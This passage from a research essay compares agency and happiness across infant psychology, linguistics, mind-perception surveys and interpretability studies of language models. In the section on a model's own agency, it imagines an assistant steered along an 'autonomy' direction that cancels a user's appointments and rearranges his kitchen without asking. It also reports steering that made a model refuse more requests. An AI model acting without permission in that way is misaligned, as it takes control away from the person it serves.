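Infants may therefore notice that an action doesn't fit a goal long before they can use the goal to predict what happens next. This weakens the case for agency somewhat, because the main reason to expect different learners to share the concept of agency is that it helps them predict. But children do seem to develop this ability by age three, since three-year-olds and adults looked towards the goal in an earlier experiment with the cartoon fish.

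The evidence that infants judge agents as good or bad is also mixed. A multi-laboratory replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), found evidence against the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, but it used a different scene and measured where infants looked instead of which character they reached for. An infant who shows no preference could still understand what the climber was trying to do.

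### Who does what in a sentence

Many grammars treat living things differently from objects, a distinction linguists call animacy. In Navajo, for example, the more animate noun has to come first. Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*, looked for the same pattern in languages that don't require it. They trained language models to label nouns as humans, other living things or inanimate things, and applied the labels to collections of sentences in 11 languages from five families.

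In all 11 languages, nouns for humans tended to be the agent of the sentence, meaning the one doing something to something else, while inanimate nouns tended to be the thing acted on. Human nouns were linked more strongly to being the agent than to being the grammatical subject. The old man is both in "the old man broke the cup" but only the subject in "the old man fell", and human nouns were less dominant in sentences of the second kind. People also find sentences easier to process when the subject is animate, according to research reviewed in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the distinction between animate and inanimate inside language models.

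Seven of the 11 languages are Indo-European, so the sample is much less varied than it may seem. The category of living things other than humans was also blurry. Native speakers who checked the Dutch labels agreed with the model on almost all the human and inanimate nouns but on only 38% of the nouns for other living things, where plants and microbes are hard to classify. *Cognitive animacy and its relation to linguistic animacy* (2021), which collected ratings of Japanese and Persian nouns, argues that animacy is a matter of degree. *Exploring the sources of animacy distinctions* reports that some grammatical markers of animacy began with other functions, so similar grammars needn't come from a shared concept.

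Animacy is also problematic as evidence for agency over happiness, because Gregorio and colleagues define it as the degree to which people perceive something as alive and sentient. A sentient being can feel as well as act, so a grammar that singles out such beings may reflect both abilities.

### Do emotion words translate?

German speakers use one word, *Glück*, for both happiness and luck. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, by Jackson, Watts and colleagues, uses thousands of such overlaps to compare emotion words in 2,474 languages. The researchers took a shared word as a sign that speakers see two emotions as similar. In Persian, one word covers grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, one word covers grief and anxiety. For each of 20 language families, the researchers worked out which of 24 emotions clustered together.

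The clusters differed a great deal between language families. On a scale where 1 means that two families group the emotions identically and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce, the average agreement was 0.09, compared with 0.35 for colours. When the researchers kept only the comparisons that were clearly above chance, the averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Language families that were geographically closer had slightly more similar clusters, which suggests that people partly inherit or borrow the meanings of emotion words.

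Jackson and colleagues also found a common structure beneath these differences. They had 200 people rate each emotion on six dimensions, including how pleasant it is (its valence), how much it arouses the body (its activation) and how dominant it makes someone feel. They then left out one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the others predicted the clusters. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families they could test, and activation in the other six. On average, leaving out valence worsened the fit by 324 points and leaving out activation by 209, compared with 36 for the next most useful dimension.

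The result has exceptions, such as some Austronesian languages that use the same word for pity and love. The researchers also applied the same ratings to every language family, so they didn't check whether speakers of each language would rate pity as equally pleasant. Even so, valence organised emotion words in families with very little else in common. People everywhere seem to distinguish feeling good from feeling bad, but "happy" and its supposed translations may cover different good feelings.

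Jackson and colleagues compared emotions with colours. They didn't test words for trying, choosing or being free, so their study doesn't establish that people agree more about agency than about happiness.

### Minds that act and minds that feel

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) compared the two concepts more directly in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot, God and a man in a persistent vegetative state. Visitors compared two characters at a time on abilities such as feeling pain or making plans. In the 2,399 completed surveys, two dimensions explained 97% of the variation in the characters' average ratings. One, which the researchers called Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and the other, Agency, included self-control, morality, memory and planning.

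People treated Agency and Experience as different ways of having a mind. They thought God had a lot of Agency but little Experience. Their judgements about who most deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. Their judgements about whom it would be most painful to harm correlated 0.26 with Agency and 0.85 with Experience.

Experience and Agency each account for about 48% of the variation in Gray and colleagues' data after the last step of the analysis, which rotates the dimensions so that each lines up with a distinct group of abilities. This figure comes from the supplement, which lists how strongly each ability is linked to the rotated dimensions. Squaring those numbers and averaging them gives each dimension's share. Gray and colleagues report 88% for Experience and 8% for Agency, but those figures describe the dimensions before rotation,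 so they don't show that people care about little except feelings.

The supplement also gives reason to doubt that people agree more about agency. Gray and colleagues compared how groups of respondents, such as men and women or more and less religious people, rated each character. Only 23 of the 234 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual threshold. At least 19 of the 23 concerned Agency, and only two clearly concerned Experience. For example, Republicans attributed less Agency than Democrats to the robot, the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and more to God and the fetus.

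Agency in this survey was closer to being a responsible adult than to having goals, and people's moral and religious views affect who seems responsible to them. Desire, which any goal-directed creature presumably needs in some form, was tied more closely to Experience. The sample was also narrow, with 78% of respondents white and 70% Christian. These are reasons to be cautious about concluding that feelings are the more universal concept. The survey is better evidence that people separate acting from feeling than that they find either one easier to recognise.

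### Would an AI share human biases?

Humans might agree about goals and feelings because evolution gave them similar brains, and an AI system wouldn't inherit that agreement. This objection seems stronger for feelings than for goals. Jackson and colleagues link valence and activation to the systems that keep the body in balance, and an AI has no body of that kind. It would have to learn the difference between pleasant and unpleasant from people's words and behaviour, though these provide plenty of evidence.

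Understanding goals could depend on the body too. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, and in Woodward's test they look equally long at both events. After using Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" to pick up toys, they began to expect other people to reach for the same toy as before. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), some psychologists concluded that infants understand reaching by doing it themselves. If so, a language model would be at a disadvantage because it has no hands.

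Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed data from 650 infants who were too young to reach and came to a different conclusion. The infants benefited most from seeing an action that had a visible effect on contact and a clear goal. A learner that only watches could use the same clues. This is good evidence that human hands aren't essential for understanding goals, but it doesn't rule out an inborn tendency to look for goals.

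### Simple meanings and complicated ones

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have proposed about 65 meanings that they believe every language can express and nobody can define in simpler terms. Their list includes "do", "want", "feel" and "good", but not "happy", which they think speakers build from simpler meanings in different ways.

Other linguists dispute the list. The Spanish verb *querer* can mean either "want" or "love", so a linguist has to decide which of its uses count as the universal "want", and one determined to find that meaning in every language probably could. Jackson and colleagues describe this kind of search as qualitative, in contrast to their own measurements. The list also omits "tree", so the absence of "happy" doesn't mean that some languages can't express it.

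If the list is roughly right, it favours neither concept. It includes "do" and "want", which are basic to being an agent, and "feel" and "good", which are basic to valence. "Happiness" also requires deciding which good feelings belong together and how long they have to last, and "a good life" requires judging what else matters. A person's agency, in the sense of effective power, is similarly complicated because it depends on which of their options are worth having, which none of the babies, film viewers or survey respondents had to judge.

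Suppose the old man's daughter and a visitor from a distant country watch him struggle up the stairs. They would probably agree at once that he is trying to reach his bedroom and that his hip hurts. They might argue at length about whether he is happy living alone, and whether he is still independent if he needs twenty minutes to get to bed.

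## What do trained models represent about agents?

A language model has to distinguish people from things to predict text well. After "the letter was signed by the", "tenant" is far more likely than "storm". Models seldom mix up the two, so they must internally represent the animacy distinction found in many grammars. Researchers have begun to trace this distinction inside models and to study what models represent about people's actions, beliefs and goals.

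### People and things

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four open models for an animacy circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that leads a model to continue a sentence with a person or a thing, depending on the context. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" should continue with a thing, such as an explosion. Another AI model suggested the nouns and verbs, and the researchers checked them by hand. After filtering, they had 9,532 pairs.

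A language model gives every candidate next word a score. The researchers averaged the scores of more than 400 words for people, such as "farmer" and "detective", and subtracted the average for more than 400 words for objects, substances and events. A model passed a pair if the result was positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". The four models passed 45 to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers looked for circuits using only the pairs that a model had passed, so their results help explain only its successes.

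To find a circuit, they estimated for each connection how much the score would change if that connection carried its signal from the "examined" sentence while the rest of the model processed the "blinded" one. They ranked the connections by this estimate, then copied over the signals of the top-ranked ones together, adding more until the copied signals reproduced 85% of the difference in score between the two sentences. For example, if the score is +2 after "examined" and −2 after "blinded", copying the circuit's signals into the "blinded" run has to raise the score to at least +1.4.

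In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the connections were enough to reproduce the difference, while the other three models needed roughly 7 to 13%. Random sets of connections of the same size reproduced almost none of it. Removing only the 20 top-ranked connections eliminated more than 90% of the effect in every model, and removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. The models therefore use these connections to choose between people and things.

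It is less clear what the circuits compute. The numbers that represent a verb before any layer processes it already separate verbs like "examined" from verbs like "blinded". Later layers turn this difference into a preference for one kind of noun. The circuits may therefore mostly use associations between verbs and people, without detecting whether anything in the scene is an agent. All the animate words in the test also named people, so it doesn't show how the models would classify an animal such as a cat. However, Punzo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models adjust when a story brings an ordinary object to life, which they couldn't do with only a fixed list of living things.

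A general animacy circuit should keep working when the sentences and target words change. The researchers tested each circuit on sentences from another collection, such as "Amanda was respected by some", on the original sentences with names as the target words, and with both changes at once. The table gives the share of sentences on which each circuit ranked the right kind of word higher.

| Model | New sentences | New target words | Both new | Full model, both new |
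|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

Most of the circuits still worked after one change, although Qwen's small circuit failed on the new sentences. None worked after both changes, but the full models still did well, so other parts of the models must also contribute. When the researchers searched again using names as the target words, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 40 to 70%.

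The correct completion of sentences like "Amanda was respected by some" is always a person, so a circuit biased towards people for any reason would do well on them, and one biased towards things would do badly. GPT-2's change from 95% to 5% may partly reflect such a bias, so I wouldn't treat the 95% as proof that its circuit had captured animacy.

If engineers used only one type of sentence to find how a household AI assistant represents "person", they would probably find a real part of the mechanism, but they might miss the parts the assistant uses to read a nurse's notes.

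### Who did what to whom

"The old man overruled his daughter" and "His daughter overruled the old man" mention the same people but describe opposite facts about his agency. To tell them apart, a model has to represent who acted on whom.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo et al., 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that describes the same event ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models tested, the activations for the original sentence were closer to those for the swapped version than to those for the passive one. People rated the passive version as more similar to the original. Grammar apparently affected the models' overall representations more than the event did.

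The information could still have been present in a few neurons. To check, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". They trained classifiers on ten of the constructions to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested them on the other two. Most classifiers scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. As a rough comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles.

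The results were better for attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. A classifier using the best head in BERT scored 79%. In most constructions, this head linked the verb more strongly to the person acting than to the person acted on. The researchers ran this test only on BERT because the test needed a model that can use the words both before and after a given word in a sentence.

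These were small, older models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained only to predict words. Newer models may represent roles more prominently. But the study suggests that if a probe for the old man's agency reads a single summary of each sentence, it might partly detect whether he is the sentence's grammatical subject.

### What other people believe

Suppose the old man is waiting at a bus stop that closed last week. To make sense of this, the assistant has to represent both his belief that the bus still stops there and the fact that it doesn't. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

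Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what a character believes. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the researchers ask the model what one character believes a container holds. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and attaches the labels of the character and container to the matching drink. When asked the question, it uses the character and container labels to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name.

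The researchers tested this account by copying activations between stories. In one story the answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in the other it was tea, the first. When they copied the middle-layer activations at the end of the question from the tea story into the coffee story, the model output "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The copied activations had carried the label "first" but not the word "tea". When the researchers copied later layers instead, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by then. Copying activations separated these two stages more clearly than a probe could have.

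If a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model attaches another label to that sentence and uses it to draw on information about Carla when answering questions about Bob. This lets the model answer questions about two people who know different things, at least in simple stories.

However, the mechanism may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three kinds of outdated information. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third case, computer code copies a list, and the copy keeps its old values after the original changes. For each case, the researchers measured how much every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct contributed to the model using the old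 information instead of the new.

Largely the same heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and code. The correlation between their contributions was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The researchers then steered 22 heads that mattered for beliefs. A direction computed from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 points on the scoring scale, slightly more than the 20.9 points from a direction computed from the belief stories. The code direction shifted them by 15.6 points. Transfer was weaker from beliefs to code, where the belief direction had only 36% of the code direction's effect.

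Humans seem to differ from the model here, because one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out a separate mechanism for beliefs in the model, and their stories all had the same simple structure. Still, a direction in the model that seems to represent what a person believes could instead represent the contents of some record of the world. It might respond in the same way to the old man's false belief about the bus and to an outdated timetable on his fridge. That could be enough to predict where he will wait, but a system that protects people has to distinguish the man from the timetable.

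### What other people want

Models can also learn to represent goals that nobody has labelled. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small network to predict the behaviour of simulated agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. The training data contained the behaviour but not the subgoals, but the paper reports that simple probes could read the current subgoal from the network's deeper layers. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's argument that a learner trained to predict should favour variables that link many observations. The probes worked less well after very long training, though, so goals that are easy to read at one stage may be harder to read later.

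Language models also represent what their users want. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used 120 messages in which the user wanted either blunt evaluation or recognition. A probe on the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct identified the user's intent even in phrasings it hadn't seen during training. A classifier that used only the words scored 48%, no better than guessing. The probe must therefore have detected something the different wordings shared, but that could have been an instruction such as "be blunt" rather than the intent behind it. According to the paper's subtitle, models represent intent more reliably than they act on it.

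In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between identifying what someone can see and using that information. They showed nine leading models pictures of coloured blocks with a person on the far side. A partition hid one block from that person. When the researchers asked which blocks the person could see, the models were right 71% of the time. When the person asked for "the largest block", meaning the largest one they could see, the models chose the right block only 12% of the time and usually picked the hidden one.

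Human adults also do worse on the second question than the first, but the gap is smaller. One model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, got all 12 of the second questions right, and several others improved greatly when they were first prompted to say what the person could see. The household assistant could make the same mistake if the old man asked for "the big pan" and it fetched one that he didn't know he owned.

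### Reading goals from movement

A robot in the old man's house would also have to infer his goals from his movements. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Stojnić and colleagues in which AI models, unlike infants, often expected an agent to go to the same location rather than the same object. A robot that made the same mistake might conclude that the man wanted to go to the kitchen counter when he actually wanted his glasses.

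For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two shapes move around, push discs, and help or obstruct each other, and each shape has one of 36 possible goals. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time in the 100 animations used for testing. The researchers also wrote a program that infers goals from movement. It guesses each shape's goal and strength and whether the two are friendly, simulates how they would move if the guess were right, and revises the guess where the simulated paths differ from the real ones.

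The program's judgements about goals correlated with people's at 0.82. The alternatives all scored below 0.6, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that is now more than a generation old. A version of the program that ignored physics identified only 35% of the goals when the two shapes were acting independently. Physics helps because the same movement can have different explanations. A shape that leaves a heavy disc alone may have no interest in it or may be too weak to move it.

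To infer goals in this way, an observer has to estimate what the agent can do. But as with the old man's bad hip, the estimate covers only abilities that affect behaviour, not those that go unused.

Zhang and colleagues found that models were better at describing simple goals than complicated intentions. They showed the nine models short animations of triangles, each as a grid of 16 still frames, and scored how much intention the models' descriptions attributed to the triangles. When one triangle chased or followed another, the descriptions were fairly close to those of typical adults. When one coaxed, mocked or deceived the other, the models averaged 2.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 for adults. Part of the gap could come from the format, since the adults in the original research watched moving films. Another difference is that AI judges scored the models' descriptions, while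 people scored the adults'.

Some of the missing ability may be present inside the models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that a simple probe on some of a video model's attention heads could distinguish characters' true beliefs from false ones. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that intervening on a video model's activations, without retraining it, improved its answers about people's goals, beliefs and next actions. An intervention can also add information, so this improvement only suggests that the ability was already there.

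### A model's own agency

"Agency" in AI research often refers to how a model behaves, such as whether it acts on its own initiative or asks for permission. This is different from how the model represents other agents. A model could understand human agency well or poorly regardless of how independently it acts.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B that corresponded to five traits of the model's own behaviour: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. Yap used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on these features, converted it into a direction in the original activations, and used that direction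 to steer the model through 50 tasks.

Adding the autonomy direction reduced the model's requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other actions, such as running code or searching the web, from 0.30 to 2.10. The other directions also mainly affected whether the model acted or asked, so Yap concluded that the five traits shared a single "agency axis". However, the way the traits were measured made this result more likely. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it ever did, so those two scores had to move in opposite directions. The main results for all five traits also relied on the same two counts, questions to the user and other actions.

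Other findings are more varied. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 runs by 80 models and described several traits, including planfulness, responsibility and energy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that models could be steered only to a limited extent on a group of traits that included "autonomous" and "goal-oriented", perhaps because training already encourages them.

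For anyone looking for a target, Yap's most useful result is that two probes can be almost equally accurate when only one has found a direction that guides behaviour in the expected way. The probes for tool use and attitude to risk accounted for 79% and 80% of the variation in their labels. Steering with the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but steering with the risk direction only suppressed its questions.

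A model's activations can also carry information about its own next steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted the model's next move in a navigation task 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. They predicted seven moves in a row 3.8% of the time, hundreds of times better than chance. The goals these plans serve are harder to identify. Smith and colleagues point out that behaviour that looks strategic may be a trained reflex, just as a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before.

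Confusing the two subjects could do harm. Suppose the builders of the household assistant find a direction labelled "autonomy" and strengthen it, hoping to make the assistant respect the old man's independence. If the direction is like Yap's, the assistant will start doing things like cancelling his dentist's appointment and reorganising his kitchen without asking him, and he will have less control over his life than before.

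### How much power someone has

Animacy and grammatical roles are only proxies for the agency that an assistant would protect. In "The old man signed the papers his son put in front of him", the old man is a person and the grammatical agent, but he may have had no real choice. Beliefs and goals are closer to that agency, since people need them to pursue what they care about. But even a complete list of the old man's beliefs and goals wouldn't include whether he has the money, keys or bus service he needs to act on them.

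Few studies, if any, have probed models for representations of how much power or autonomy a person has. Some related research looks at behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) measured features such as first-person pronoun use and success at persuasion in conversations between AI speakers of high and low status. Models that change how they speak must be responding to status in some way, but these results don't show what the models represent internally. Status is also a poor guide to effective power, since a retired judge may command great respect and still be unable to leave the house without help.

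A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could write pairs of stories in which the old man spends Tuesday at home, in the same mood and health. In one story the buses are running and he has the fare, and in the other the route has closed. His behaviour is identical, so a probe that separated the stories would have to use information about what he could have done. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting facts about buses, researchers could test it on stories about who controls his bank account or holds the front-door key. They would also need stories in which he is content but powerless, or free but miserable, because otherwise the probe might find something closer to the emotion vectors that other researchers have extracted from language models. They could then steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether its description of what he could do changes.

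If such a probe worked for buses but failed for bank accounts, the model might still encode every fact about his options, but it would have no single representation of his power for builders to use as a target.

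## What do trained models represent about emotion and wellbeing?

Researchers have searched language models for representations of emotion much more than for representations of people's power over their own lives. They had good reason to expect to find emotion, because frustrated customers write differently from satisfied ones, and a model can predict the next sentence better if it can tell which is writing. But on most theories, emotions are only part of welfare. Some of the states that researchers have labelled "welfare" or "value" also concern the model's own performance rather than how well a person's life is going.

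### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who feel it. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. To remove influences unrelated to emotion, they found the main directions in which activations vary across neutral conversations and removed those directions from the difference. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations for that emotion.

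The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the readings moved towards unpleasant emotions.

The researchers also computed the first principal component of the 171 vectors, which is the direction along which the vectors differ most. Joy and contentment fell towards one end and fear and sadness towards the other, though nobody had told the model to arrange emotions by pleasantness. An emotion's position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of its valence.

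Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses by giving it pairs of activities and asking which it preferred. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

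They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the effects of steering closely matched the original correlations (*r* = 0.85). The vectors therefore influence the model's stated choices as well as its tone.

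These vectors would be less useful for keeping track of the old man, because they follow whichever emotion matters at each point in the text rather than one person's emotions. If a story describes him laughing at a joke while his daughter worries about his cough, the readings can change from one phrase to the next. The model can still work out who felt what by looking back at earlier words, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represents one character's emotional state.

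The readings can also mix the old man's feelings with the assistant's planned reply. In another test, the researchers took readings just before the model answered 12 emotional messages, including one about a dead dog and one about a burglar at the door. The "loving" vector was elevated for all 12, which fits the model's tendency to respond with sympathy. A household assistant that detected "loving" in its own activations could easily attribute that emotion to the old man when it came from the reply the assistant was about to give.

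The success of this research also doesn't show that models represent emotions better than other concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the same method could extract many other concepts, and they don't suggest that emotions have a special status or are represented more strongly. Nobody seems to have applied the method to agency, for example by writing 1,200 stories about people who control their own lives and 1,200 about people who don't.

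### Emotions in other models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two much smaller open models, with only nine stories per emotion. The correlation between the first component and human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These models differ from Claude in their developers, design and training data, so this is good evidence that language models commonly learn to distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

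The correlation was strongest at different depths in Apertus and Gemma. In Apertus, it was close to zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high in the early layers and collapsed around the middle, although the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed there. The direction that best matched valence also shifted between layers. When Apertus read stories it had written, the cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49 in absolute value. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.) A valence direction found at one layer therefore might not measure valence at another.

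The source of the stories also affected the results for arousal, meaning how intense or excited an emotion is. Both models read stories by Apertus and stories by Gemma. Valence appeared with both sets, but arousal correlated with the second component at more than 0.4 with Gemma's stories and at no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method much more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The model that read them, Gemma 2 27B, had been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The first component of its emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 and accounted for 27% of the variation among the vectors, about the same share as in Claude. Models evidently don't need assistant training to learn valence.

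Some of this structure comes from individual words. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 using only the fixed numbers that represent each token before any layer processes the story. The later layers improve on this, but part of what looks like an understanding of feelings may be knowledge that words like "grief" and "funeral" are associated. Hollowell also cites research by Jeong in which implementation differences reduced agreement between studies to almost nothing, so similar results from different methods need careful checking.

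Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, gave models Reddit comments that readers had labelled by emotion, and measured how easily a classifier could separate each pair of emotions. A map of the emotions based on these measurements matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The map was slightly curved, but a linear approximation fit it fairly well.

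In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared emotion directions across eight collections of text, including German plays and Hindi short stories. The directions were very similar to those from the researchers' own artificial sentences, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94. This fits the earlier evidence that valence organises emotion words in many human languages.

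According to Hollowell, the leading components that Reichman and colleagues found resemble valence and dominance. Dominance is the sense of being in control, which makes it the closest concept to agency in emotion research. But someone can feel in control while losing a lot of power, as when a man confidently signs his house over to a swindler.

### Reward and punishment in a maze

Emotion vectors come from stories about feelings, but Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, started with a task unrelated to feelings. They built a maze from three emoji with no obvious emotional associations. The model received a reward for landing on one emoji, which they called Gold, a penalty for landing on another, called Mold, and a very small penalty for landing on ordinary path squares. The words "Gold" and "Mold" never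 appeared in the model's input. At each step, the input listed which emoji lay to the north, east, south and west, and the model replied with a single letter.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do well in the maze. They then averaged its activations on routes that ended on Gold and subtracted its average activations on other routes. They did the same for Mold. The two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions, so they could serve as the two ends of one axis.

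The vectors also affected tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the Mold vector made the model's answers gloomier, reduced its confidence in them and led it to refuse more requests. On maths problems, the model fell into loops of self-doubt ("Wait — no, that's not right"). Adding the Gold vector had the opposite effects. Without steering, the model's position on the axis correlated with whether it had answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly.

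Han and colleagues then added the same vectors to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the maze, and found the same effects. They concluded that the axis existed before the training, which only connected the maze to it. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning that it represents how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

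The evidence that the axis already existed is fairly strong, since a direction that represented nothing in the untrained model shouldn't have had such specific effects on it. It is less clear that reward itself connects a task to the axis, because the effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of rewards. Perhaps any training that teaches a model what counts as success has a similar effect.

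A replication in progress by Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, is consistent with this. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two vectors went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 once the model had learned the maze. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, the cosine stayed near zero. With only one such model, it is hard to tell whether poor performance or the different model family kept it there.

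The axis is only weakly related to the emotion vectors. Gold fell on the pleasant side of the valence component and Mold on the unpleasant side, as expected if the axis has something to do with feeling good or bad. But the cosine between the axis and that component was only 0.12, so the component accounts for less than 2% of the axis's squared length.

### Being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without training the model. They wrote conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to meet a secret rule, such as including a dash, and gets only "+1" or "−1" after each attempt. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph the player writes after working out the rule, and subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average after it. This gave them a direction for having just done what the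 task required.

The direction also worked for rules that the researchers hadn't used to find it. The model's activation along it fell when the model was about to abandon an approach to a maths problem, and was higher for correct computer code than for code with errors. Steering towards the high end made the model more confident and less likely to change its approach, while steering towards the low end made it backtrack and fill its code with rambling comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's estimate of how likely its current approach is to achieve its goals, and note that its effects resemble those of Han and colleagues' axis.

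A further experiment helps to distinguish confidence from liking. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over the others in a list. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest reading on the axis rose from 21% to 36% after this training, but only when the word was in the model's own answer. Steering the same word upwards in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis therefore seems to reflect whether the model is doing well by saying "grapefruit", rather than whether grapefruit is good.

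Ordinary user requests show the difference more clearly. Questions about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* had some of the lowest readings, while requests to extract a figure from a passage and return it in a fixed format had some of the highest. If the old man's assistant used this direction to measure his welfare, it would conclude that he was better off when he asked for data extraction than when he asked about a ballet.

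### Asking models what made them happy

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, began with models' answers instead of their activations. They placed two conversations in a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked it which "made you more happy / less sad". They calculated a score for each conversation from many such comparisons across 56 models. They also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy).

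Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, and they agreed more closely in larger models. At 0.47, one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable. The trend with size suggests that the answers aren't just noise. But both measures rely on verbal questions about happiness, and larger models may just be better at answering such questions consistently.

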